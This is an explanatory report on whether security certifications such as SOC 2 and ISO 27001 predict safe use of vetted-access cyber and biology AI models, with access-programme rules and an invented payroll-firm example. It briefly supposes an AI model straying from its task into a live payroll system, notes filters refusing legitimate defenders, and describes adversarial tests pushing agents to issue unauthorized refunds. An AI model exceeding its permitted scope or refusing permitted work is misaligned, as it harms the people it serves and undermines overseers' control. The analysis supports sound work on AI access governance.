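# Do security compliance certifications predict safe deployment of powerful AI models?

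## How do AI companies decide who may use their most powerful models?

Vetted access is the practice of releasing an AI model, or some of a model's abilities, only to applicants whom the developer has checked. As of December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both run programmes of this kind, mostly for models that are unusually good at hacking or at biology. Applicants show who they are, describe the work they want to do and promise to keep certain safeguards in place. Some of them can also hand over a security certificate, in which an outside auditor vouches for the way an organisation protects its information. The two that come up most are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a kind of report that accountants write on a company's safeguards. (Strictly, a SOC 2 audit produces a report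 and no certificate, but customers use the two for the same purpose.)

Businesses have long asked their suppliers for security compliance certifications. AI companies have more recently begun asking their customers for them, with a broader aim. They want assurance that customers will handle a dangerous tool responsibly, as well as keep their systems reasonably secure. This report examines whether a certification can provide that assurance. AI companies rely on certifications less than one might expect when deciding who may use their most powerful models.

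### Why companies hold some models back

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's ordinary models block most security work because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Classifiers, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, do the blocking.

Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos, so that they can search their own code for security flaws. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Criminals with the same list could have tried to use those flaws to break into systems.

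Filters also stop honest security staff. By the summer, many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6 Cyber, a more permissive version of one of its general models, for vetted defenders only. Days earlier, the company had said it was delaying another model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks.

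In biology, too, a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine or a diagnostic test may also help somebody who wants to do harm. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI gives this as its reason for vetting life-science customers.

A company can share some of a powerful model's benefits without vetting every user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) rests on the idea that a model is riskiest when people can type instructions directly to it. Customers who receive only a finished product, such as a suggested repair for their own code, cannot steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic therefore lets many more companies run Mythos scans than prompt Mythos directly. Vetting matters for companies with direct access, but probably only for a while, because in June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have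 models of this strength within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

### Three ways access can go wrong

Once an AI company gives an organisation access to a model, that organisation becomes a deployer, meaning it uses the model or builds it into its own services. Deployment can then go wrong in three ways.

*Diversion* occurs when access reaches people the AI company never approved. A thief might steal an employee's login, a contractor might lend one to a colleague at another firm, or the deployer might secretly resell its access. *Misuse* is deliberately harmful use by anyone with access, approved or not. For example, an approved penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how, might point the model at a target that never hired them. *Unsafe operation* can happen without bad intent. Staff running a test might give the model a wider network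 connection than the test needs and stop watching, and the model might then damage a system outside the agreed limits.

Diversion and misuse can overlap, as when a thief steals a login and uses it to attack a hospital, but they have different causes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. For example, replacing passwords with hardware keys makes login theft harder but doesn't stop an approved employee with a grudge from misusing the model.

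Diversion, misuse and unsafe operation are each different from a breach, which is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems or data. Security certificates mostly concern breaches, and most of the statistics count breaches. A breach at a deployer can lead to diversion, but many breaches expose customer records without affecting any AI account. Misuse and unsafe operation can also happen at a firm that has never been breached.

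### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched its hacking programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. The programme has had two tiers since August, when OpenAI published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue makes several general models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to an attack. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and for writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It adds GPT-5.6 Cyber and, with a further approval, GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, individuals can apply only for Blue.

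A company that wants access starts by filling out a form. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then runs a "Know Your Business" check, meant to establish that the company is real, and OpenAI does its own review of eligibility and suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets only a few technical conditions. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so that every employee logs in through one system that the customer controls. Programs that call GPT-6 Cyber must by default connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

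Individuals go through a government ID check, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of their devices, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must sign in with a physical security key, and existing members had until 1 October 2026 to get one. The onboarding guide for companies lists no equivalent requirement, so on this point the published rules are stricter for individuals than for companies.

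Much of the remaining control comes from contract terms. OpenAI's published terms for Trusted Access for Cyber require the customer to warrant that its answers on the application form are true, limit access to its own staff who need it, and report suspected unauthorised use immediately. The customer may not share or sell its access without written consent. A false answer is a material breach, and the customer must cover third parties' claims if its use breaks the terms. OpenAI acknowledges in the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

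OpenAI's guides to Daybreak do not name any security certificate or require applicants to have one. The company may ask for "verification or trust information", and an applicant could presumably offer its ISO certificate in response.

The biology terms put more weight on insiders. An organisation that applies to use OpenAI's general models for biology declares, among other things, that it has:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting, for instance anonymously;
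- basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, a split of sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and for overseeing access to the programme.

The applicant also promises to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. These are sensible things to ask about if the worry is a scientist with bad intentions, because a login rule cannot help in that case. However, the answers are still declarations, which the applicant makes by ticking a box and signing.

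OpenAI again has two tiers for its specialised life-science models, GPT-Rosalind. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, under closer monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and gives a limited set of approved organisations access to the newest model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation must be verified and describe its research, and then a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms. OpenAI's *Rosalind* also states that use through the programming interface needs separate approval. The GPT-Rosalind guide mentions SOC 2 to reassure customers about OpenAI's own platform, not as a requirement for access.

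### Anthropic's programmes

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its restricted cybersecurity AI programme started on 7 April with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to roughly 200 (also reported in Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations based on the potential consequences of an attack on their code. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

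Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic did not list them in its June announcement, and in August it described them only as "strict security control requirements". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a certificate played any part in admitting the 200 organisations that have had the strongest model for longest.

Anthropic discloses the conditions of its Cyber Verification Program much more fully. The program began with a single level of access to less capable models, and in October 2026 Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos. The table, drawn from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, lists the conditions for use inside the applicant's own organisation. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use the model without a person logging in. Phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or hardware key,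 which a fake website cannot capture.

| Tier | Who can apply | Safeguards the applicant attests to | What else Anthropic wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals; no default limit on users | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Identity or business verification; a description of the security work |
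| Red Team Access | Organisations only; up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; accounts on the company's domain; devices the organisation controls; limits on outgoing network connections; background checks | Further proofs, which differ by type of applicant |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only; up to 25 users | Everything in the Red Team list, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Authority to test critical systems; an account of what the Red Team tier does not allow; in-depth review with the US government |

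Defense Access is for ordinary security teams. Red Team Access is for people who test systems by attacking them, such as penetration testers and a company's own "red team", the staff who act as attackers. Specialized Access is for tests on systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers. The Glasswing partners are moving into Specialized Access.

The safeguards in the third column match the three outcomes fairly well. Short-lived keys and phishing-resistant login are meant to prevent diversion, since a stolen key soon stops working. Background checks address misuse. Limits on outgoing connections address unsafe operation because they should contain a model that strays from its task, though they also hinder theft. But the applicant attests to all these safeguards itself. Anthropic can confirm a few through its own account settings, but it relies on the applicant's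 word for others, such as background checks or the state of a laptop. It aims to decide Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks (longer at the moment, because of demand), which suggests that it doesn't inspect applicants' offices.

AI companies can refuse access for reasons that have little to do with an applicant's safeguards. Anthropic explained in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it weighs an organisation's legal environment, the risk that capabilities could be diverted and the risk that somebody could compel access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An auditor checking a firm's password rules would learn almost nothing about these factors.

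Anthropic does not decide alone either. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending them for all customers. It was offering Mythos 5 again by August. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, criticises AI companies for setting access standards ad hoc, with no shared criteria. It also raises the questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. Anthropic's October rules go some way towards publishing criteria, and the recourse they offer is to apply again after seven days.

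### Where a certificate counts

In the published rules of all these programmes, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 appear as evidence about the applicant in one place: Red Team Access, for an organisation that wants the model for its own in-house team. Such an applicant must prove that it has a security programme, and Anthropic accepts any one of these:

- the part of its most recent annual report that deals with cybersecurity;
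- an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that is still valid, or else a SOC 2 report of the kind called Type II;
- a paid bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least 12 months.

Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector. Whichever proof it uses, the applicant must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, and show that the team is competent, for instance through individual testers' qualifications or a redacted test report. The certificate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, because it meets only part of one of several requirements, and either of two quite different documents would meet that part equally well.

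Anthropic treats an annual report, a certificate and a bug bounty as interchangeable proof of an applicant's security, and gives no reason. The annual report contains the applicant's own description of its security, written under lawyers' oversight. The certificate records an outside auditor's opinion. A bug bounty is closer to an ongoing test, because strangers with a financial motive keep trying to find holes, but its existence does not show how many they found or how fast the company fixed them. Treating the three alike makes sense if the aim is only to establish that a security programme exists. It would be harder to defend if Anthropic meant the proof to separate safer applicants from riskier ones, because three such different kinds of evidence are unlikely to be equally informative.

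Other applicants to the same tier need no such certificate. A cybersecurity or penetration-testing firm can qualify with one of four proofs: a listing as an authority that assigns official numbers to newly discovered flaws, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), a recent credit for discovering a flaw, or a testing accreditation. Most of these show skill and professional standing. A recent credit for finding a flaw in someone else's software is evidence of talent but rather weak evidence that the firm protects its own credentials. Smaller testing firms must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two qualified testers and a recent client document. Government red teams supply the same details about team, authorisation and competence as in-house teams, but do not have to prove that they have a security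 programme. All these applicants must still attest to the safeguards in the table, and meeting the requirements in a row does not guarantee approval.

Even where the certificate does count, Anthropic publishes few requirements for it. Applicants should link to something that Anthropic can check independently, or upload the full, dated document, and the name on it must match the organisation's name. A page on the applicant's own website that lists the certificate can be enough. Anthropic publishes no condition on scope, meaning the systems and teams that the audit covered. An applicant could in principle present a valid certificate for a billing system while its red team works on machines that no auditor has looked at. Anthropic may well ask about scope during a review, but it does not say so in advance.

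An earlier US rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, gave this kind of assurance a firmer role. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips and of the most capable models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies that wanted general approval to build data centres abroad with those chips would have had to meet security requirements at the level of FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government clears cloud services for federal use. They could not have substituted an annual report or bug bounty for outside-assessed security. The requirements also had a narrower purpose, which was to protect the chips and weights from theft, and the rule contained little about how people used a model once they had it. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most companies would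 have had to comply, so there is little or no record of whether approved data centres would have been safer than others.

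## What does a security certificate say about the company that holds it?

A SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate count equally under Anthropic's rules, but the accountants behind the first and the auditors behind the second do different work and produce very different documents. In both cases the company has a large say in which of its systems they examine, and for an AI company that choice can matter more than anything the audit finds.

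### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 for companies that provide services to other companies, such as payroll or data storage. A payroll provider may have thousands of customers who want to know whether their employees' data is safe, and it can't let each of them send an inspector. So it pays one accounting firm to examine its safeguards and shows the report to all its customers.

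A company's management chooses what the accountants will examine for a SOC 2 report. The examination generally covers one or more systems that provide services, not the whole company, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Management also chooses which of the five categories in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) to include. Security is compulsory and the other four are optional, according to PECB, an organisation that trains and certifies auditors.

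Management then writes a description of the system, including its boundaries and its security controls, which are specific safeguards such as two-step login or a regular review of who has access. The accountants check this description, but management is responsible for its content, according to Linford & Co, a US audit firm. If the system runs on another company's servers, management can leave that company's controls out of the description. Management also signs a statement that the description is fair and that the controls worked.

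Next the accountants test the controls against the Trust Services Criteria. The security category has 33 criteria, most of them broad. One requires the company to restrict physical access to its buildings and protected information to authorised staff, but each company decides how to do so, and two companies' controls might be completely different. The accountants usually check a sample for each control. If the control is that a manager approves every new account, they might pick 25 accounts created during the year and ask to see the approvals.

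Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are examples of how a company might meet it. A company doesn't have to address every one. For instance, one criterion concerns hiring competent people, and one of its points of focus is considering the background of staff and contractors. A company could meet that criterion without running formal background checks, as long as its accountants were satisfied. A SOC 2 report may therefore contain no evidence of the background checks that Anthropic's Red Team applicants attest to. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that AICPA's 2022 update revised the points of focus but not the criteria.

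Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, AICPA ties those objectives to the company's commitments to its customers and to what the system must do to fulfil them, so the accountants measure the company largely against its own promises. A payroll provider, for example, promises to keep salary data private but is unlikely to have promised that its engineers won't use an AI model to attack a stranger's network. AICPA's definition of security mentions "misuse of software", but in a passage about protecting the company's own information and systems. Accountants also don't generally use these criteria to report on whether a company obeys its contracts, so an ordinary SOC 2 examination would not cover whether an applicant obeys the access terms it has signed with an AI company.

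The finished report contains management's description and signed statement, and the accountants' opinion. A Type II report also lists each test and its result. If a control failed a test, the accountants record an exception, for example that IT removed two of 25 leavers' accounts late. They can still give a clean opinion if they judge that the controls met the criteria overall, so a reader who checks only whether the opinion is clean will miss the exceptions. If the accountants find a more serious problem, they can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one.

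Some readers don't check whether a report contains an auditor's opinion. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls opening a "SOC 2" report from a client's supplier and finding a description, a list of controls and management's own assurance that all was well. The supplier had written the document itself, and no accountant had signed it.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and the accountants give no opinion on whether anybody followed them. For a Type II report, they test how the controls worked over a period. PECB gives that period as 3 to 12 months, while *Build trust and differentiate with SOC 2 attestation* (2025), a brochure from BSI, a British certification company that offers these examinations, gives it as typically 12. Anthropic is right to insist on Type II, since a written rule about deleting old accounts does little good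 if nobody deletes them. But even a Type II report covers only a past period, so a report on the year to June contains nothing about a system that the company set up in October.

The accounting profession also says that only people who know the system and how it interacts with its customers and suppliers should rely on SOC 2 reports. An AI company doesn't fit that group well, because the applicant uses its service, not the reverse. Accountants also offer a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which anyone may read. It normally covers the whole organisation's security programme, including controls that suppliers run, so it is closer to what an AI company wants to know. Anthropic's list of accepted proofs includes SOC 2 but not SOC for Cybersecurity.

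### How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines that organisations use to find and reduce their security risks. The organisation sets the system's scope, assesses the risks within it, decides what to do about each one and records its decisions in a Statement of Applicability. ISO27001security, a website about the standard, lists the scope, the risk assessment process and this statement among 14 documents that an organisation needs for certification.

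ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 possible controls, and an organisation marks the ones it will implement as applicable, according to IBM's guide. It must justify any it leaves out. For example, a company that writes no software can reasonably exclude the controls on secure coding. The standard is more uniform than SOC 2 because every organisation at least considers the same list.

An outside certification body then audits the system in two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors check whether the organisation understands the requirements, agree the scope and plan the rest of the audit. Stage 2 usually follows six to eight weeks later, normally on site, according to *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained* by ISOQAR, a certification body. ISOQAR normally expects the system to have been running for at least three months by then. The Stage 2 auditors evaluate whether the controls work in practice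 and, according to the audit firm Schellman, whether the organisation meets its own internal requirements as well as the standard.

The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a fuller one for renewal. Certification bodies also have rules to follow. The final draft of one set, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), sets out how to calculate the length of an audit, starting from the number of people who work for the organisation. It also provides for sampling when there are many sites, and for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate.

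An outsider usually learns much less from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate than from a SOC 2 report. The certificate is a page or two with the organisation's name, the dates and a sentence about scope. It does not list the auditors' tests or the faults they found, though the organisation must correct serious faults before it gets the certificate and promise to correct minor ones. An AI company would have to ask for the Statement of Applicability to see which controls the organisation had chosen.

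ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to reassess its risks when something significant changes. If a company gives a dozen engineers a powerful hacking model, and their work is within the certificate's scope, the company should consider what could go wrong and write down what it will do about it. A conscientious auditor would ask to see this. However, the next surveillance audit may be almost a year away, so the engineers could have the model for most of a year before an auditor checks.

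Anthropic lists certificates including ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 Type I and II for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and deals with its consumer products separately. A customer who read only "Anthropic is ISO 27001 certified" would not know which products the certificate covered.

### Schemes with more fixed rules

Besides FedRAMP, the US government's clearance for cloud services, three schemes often come up when companies vet each other. PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard. HITRUST is a private American scheme that began in healthcare. Cyber Essentials is a basic scheme backed by the British government. All four give an organisation less freedom to design its own controls than SOC 2 does.

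| Scheme | Who checks | How prescriptive the rules are | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | An approved assessor for the largest firms; many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire themselves | Very: 12 groups of requirements, down to the minimum length of a password | Yearly, often with outside scans for weaknesses every three months |
| FedRAMP (traditional route) | An accredited assessor tests, and a government agency decides | Very: more than 300 controls at the moderate level | Yearly tests, with monthly reporting in between |
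| HITRUST | An approved outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | Fairly to very: the number of requirements rises with the level | Every one or two years, depending on the level |
| Cyber Essentials | A certification body reviews the organisation's own answers; for the "Plus" level an assessor tests its devices | Short but specific: five kinds of technical control | Yearly |

A certificate is easier to interpret when its requirements are fixed. An AI company that sees a Cyber Essentials certificate knows that the holder has committed to installing critical updates within 14 days and using multi-factor login for its cloud services. It can't learn anything that specific from a SOC 2 opinion alone.

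But detailed rules can still cover the wrong systems. PCI DSS protects card numbers, and merchants often isolate the systems that handle them, partly so that auditors have less to inspect. A red team's computers would ideally be kept separate from those systems, and so fall outside the audit. FedRAMP covers the cloud service that a company sells to the government, which may be unrelated to the model its researchers use. Cyber Essentials is much less thorough than either, but it normally covers the whole organisation, including cloud services that hold its data, so it might cover an AI workspace that a far more expensive audit would miss.

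### Do the AI schemes test for misuse?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to artificial intelligence. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so both developers and deployers can get certified. According to RiskProfs, a compliance website, it contains 38 controls, and an organisation selects those that fit its risks and justifies leaving out the rest. The organisation must also assess the impact of its AI systems, monitor them and audit itself, according to a summary from iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

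One group of controls in ISO 42001 covers how an organisation uses AI. It requires processes for responsible use and for keeping to a system's intended purpose, according to ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.9*. An auditor would want to see the rules, evidence that staff know them and records that somebody checks compliance. If a deployer lets its engineers attack only systems whose owners have agreed, the auditor could ask how it enforces this rule. These controls are more relevant to misuse than anything in ISO/IEC 27001, but the auditor is still examining a process. The audit does not test whether engineers can be persuaded to attack a forbidden target, and the auditor would not normally review their sessions with the model to see whether any of them has already attacked one.

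AIUC-1 involves much more testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. An outside auditor checks the company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. When the audit firm Sensiba gained provisional accreditation, it announced that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the certificate lasts twelve months, and its holder needs new technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

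The tests are most useful against unsafe operation. AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A tester tries to get the agent to issue unauthorized refunds or open restricted data. The company must also limit the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log what it does, but it can choose whether to require a person to approve sensitive actions. AIUC checks how the agent behaves, which none of the other schemes here would do.

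The two requirements on misuse are less demanding. One covers cyberattacks and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both ask the company to "implement or document" guardrails. The main evidence for each is the model developer's own test results on the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Evidence that the company detects malicious requests is supplemental. This makes some sense for a company that builds a shopping assistant on another developer's model, but much less as proof that a company should be trusted with a hacking model, because a company applying to Anthropic for access could satisfy the cyber requirement with Anthropic's own test results.

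AIUC-1 also addresses misuse by requiring a certified company to have an acceptable-use policy and tools that look for violations, such as attempts to generate harmful content. Outside testers check for harmful outputs every quarter, although AIUC's examples are mostly things that would embarrass a business, such as angry replies, bias and offensive content. A company can have the tests cover other risks it chooses. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser also notes that the certified company decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. If a company's engineers use a model through the AI developer's own interface, the company may have no agent to certify.

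Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 tests whether people at a certified organisation misuse a model. They don't replace the older certificates either, and some companies collect several. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says its AIUC-1 certification is one part of a programme that also includes a SOC 2 Type II report, and it is working towards both ISO certificates.

### What an auditor would look at

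The table rates each scheme on diversion, misuse and unsafe operation. The ratings apply only if the audit covers the place where people use the model, which it often doesn't. They are judgements based on what the schemes require and do not measure results.

| Scheme | Diversion | Misuse | Unsafe operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Strong: approvals for new accounts, removal of leavers, access reviews, login settings | Weak: code of conduct, activity logs, background checks if the company lists them | Partial: approval of system changes, alerts, handling of incidents |
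| ISO/IEC 27001 | Strong: access rules and records, agreements with suppliers | Weak: staff screening, disciplinary process, logs | Partial: separation of test systems from live ones, network rules |
| PCI DSS | Strong around card data: individual accounts, multi-factor login, access reviews | Weak: screening before hiring, daily log reviews | Partial: network separation, control of changes |
| FedRAMP | Strong: detailed account and login rules, continuous monitoring | Partial: staff screening, insider-threat training, log reviews | Partial: network connections blocked unless approved, control of changes |
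| HITRUST | Strong at the highest level: access approvals and reviews | Weak: screening, penalties for breaking rules, logs | Partial: network rules, control of changes |
| Cyber Essentials | Partial: multi-factor login, removal of old accounts, limits on administrators | None | Weak: firewalls and secure settings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Weak: who is responsible for each AI system | Partial: rules on responsible use and evidence that staff follow them | Partial: impact assessments, monitoring plans, operating records |
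| AIUC-1 | Strong for the certified agent: quarterly access reviews, login checks | Weak: the model developer's test results, acceptable-use policy | Strong for the certified agent: live tests of whether it exceeds its permissions |

The diversion column has the most entries because most of these schemes were developed to keep outsiders away from data. An auditor can check whether each person with access has permission, but this check doesn't help much against misuse.

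### A payroll firm with a clean report

Larkfield is an invented payroll software company with 300 employees. It has a SOC 2 Type II report with a clean opinion for the twelve months to 30 June 2026. The report covers the payroll product's web application, its customer database and the staff who run them. In October, twelve of Larkfield's engineers set up a separate workspace where they test the company's software with AI models. In December, Larkfield applies for Red Team Access so that the engineers can use a cyber-capable model in that workspace. It uploads the report as proof that it has a security programme.

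Going by Anthropic's published rules, this is a perfectly good proof. Suppose the report includes these results:

- IT removes a leaver's account within one working day. The accountants checked 25 of the year's 60 leavers and found that IT had removed one account four days late.
- Managers review who can open the customer database every quarter. The accountants checked two of the four reviews and found no problem.
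- New employees pass a background check before they start. The accountants checked 15 of 50 new employees and found no problem.

An AI company can reasonably conclude from this report that Larkfield is a real business whose security staff keep records, and that it mostly followed its own rules for a year. A sham company with a newly invented security programme could not easily produce such a report.

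Some of the findings may carry over to the twelve engineers. If Larkfield hired them through the same process as everyone else, they probably passed a background check. Larkfield loses 60 of its 300 staff a year, and at that rate two or three of the twelve would leave within a year. If they sign in to the workspace with their normal company account, they will lose access when IT deletes it, usually within a day. But if the team keeps an API key in a shared file, a former engineer who copied the key can keep using the model after that. Anthropic requires customers to replace keys every seven days, which would limit this to about a week if Larkfield complies. Larkfield attests that it does, but the accountants have not checked this.

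The report doesn't cover most of what could go wrong in the workspace. A contractor might borrow an engineer's login and pass it to a friend at another firm. The accountants checked who could open the customer database, but the contractor never used it. One of the twelve might use the model to break into a competitor's website, which an employee with no criminal record can do as easily as anyone. Or the engineers might leave the model running overnight with too much network access, and it might get from the test copy of the software into the live payroll system. The report has some indirect value here because it covers the live system, where good alerts might detect the model. But it provides no evidence about the limits that should have kept the model out of that system.

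An AI company could discover the gap by reading management's description of the system, which would not mention the workspace. It would be less likely to notice if Larkfield sent only a link to a web page announcing its SOC 2 report. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could be even more confusing. If its scope were "development and operation of payroll software", an AI company might well assume that it included the engineers who test that software, even if the auditors did not know about them.

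Larkfield could add the workspace to its next SOC 2 examination. It would first have to write suitable controls, such as a manager's written approval before every test and a monthly review of what the engineers asked the model to do. The accountants could then test whether Larkfield followed those controls, but they would need some months of records. An "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which AICPA's standards also allow, would be quicker. The parties choose specific checks, and an accountant carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion. For example, Larkfield and the AI company could ask an accountant to compare the list of active API keys with the names of the twelve engineers and to look for a signed approval for each of the last 20 tests. Those two checks would address more of the AI company's concerns than the entire clean report does, though 20 signatures would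 not show whether the engineers had kept to the targets the manager approved.

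## What would it take to show that a certificate predicts safe use?

To find out whether Larkfield's clean report predicts safe use by its twelve engineers, researchers would have to follow organisations with and without certificates and count how many in each group use AI models unsafely. Reading the audit rules can't settle this.

### Prediction and cause

A certificate *predicts* safe use if organisations that hold one have fewer problems than those that don't, whatever the reason. Certification *causes* safe use if going through it makes an organisation safer than it would otherwise have been. Either can be true without the other. If careful companies get certified because the audit is easy for them, certified companies will be safer even if the audit changes nothing about how they work, but putting a careless company through it wouldn't help. Certification could also make every company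 that gets it a little safer, but if those are mostly companies that attackers already target, such as banks, they might still have as many problems as the rest. An AI company then couldn't use the certificate to judge which applicants are more likely to use its models safely.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. An AI company deciding whether to admit an applicant also needs only a good prediction. It would need evidence that certification causes safer use if it wanted to make every applicant get certified, or to pay for their audits.

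Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many fields assume a model that explains well must also predict well. Evidence that audits improve security on average would therefore not show an AI company which applicants to accept.

Causation still matters a little when deciding who gets access, because applicants respond to rules. If an AI company starts requiring certificates, careless companies that want the model will buy them. Certificates that predicted safe use only because careful companies chose to get them would then predict it less well. The AI company would have to keep measuring this after introducing the requirement.

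### A worked example with invented numbers

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access, and 5% of them would suffer a diversion within a year if admitted. This 5% is the base rate, the risk before the AI company knows anything about a particular applicant. Suppose also that 60% of the organisations that would suffer a diversion hold a certificate, compared with 80% of the others.

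| | Diversion within a year | No diversion | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 30 | 760 | 790 | 3.8% |
| Not certified | 20 | 190 | 210 | 9.5% |
| All applicants | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table. To find the risk for a certified applicant, take the share of all applicants that are certified and will suffer a diversion, and divide it by the share that are certified:

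(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.79 ≈ 3.8%

For an uncertified applicant, the sum is (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.21 ≈ 9.5%.

Doctors face the same problem with medical tests and use a measure called the likelihood ratio. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines it as the probability of a test result in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who don't. Here the "disease" is a future diversion, and the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 for holding a certificate and 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 for lacking one. Multiplying the odds of diversion by this ratio gives the new odds. A 5% risk is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.039, a risk of 3.8% with a certificate, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.105, a risk of 9.5% without one.

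A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless, and ratios further from 1 are stronger evidence. Deeks and Altman count a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. In one of their examples, having smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease, which raises a 10% chance of the disease to about 70%. The invented certificate is a much weaker sign. For it to have a ratio of 0.1, only 8% of the organisations that will later have a diversion could hold one, compared with 80% of the rest.

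Even so, an AI company might want to know that one applicant is two and a half times as risky as another. Refusing everyone without a certificate would prevent 20 of the 50 diversions, but it would also turn away 190 organisations that would have had none.

Now suppose that organisations that will suffer a diversion hold certificates at the same 80% rate as the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. Of the 800 certified applicants, 40 suffer a diversion, as do 10 of the 200 uncertified ones. The risk is 5% in both groups, so the AI company learns nothing about diversion risk from the certificate, however thorough the audit was.

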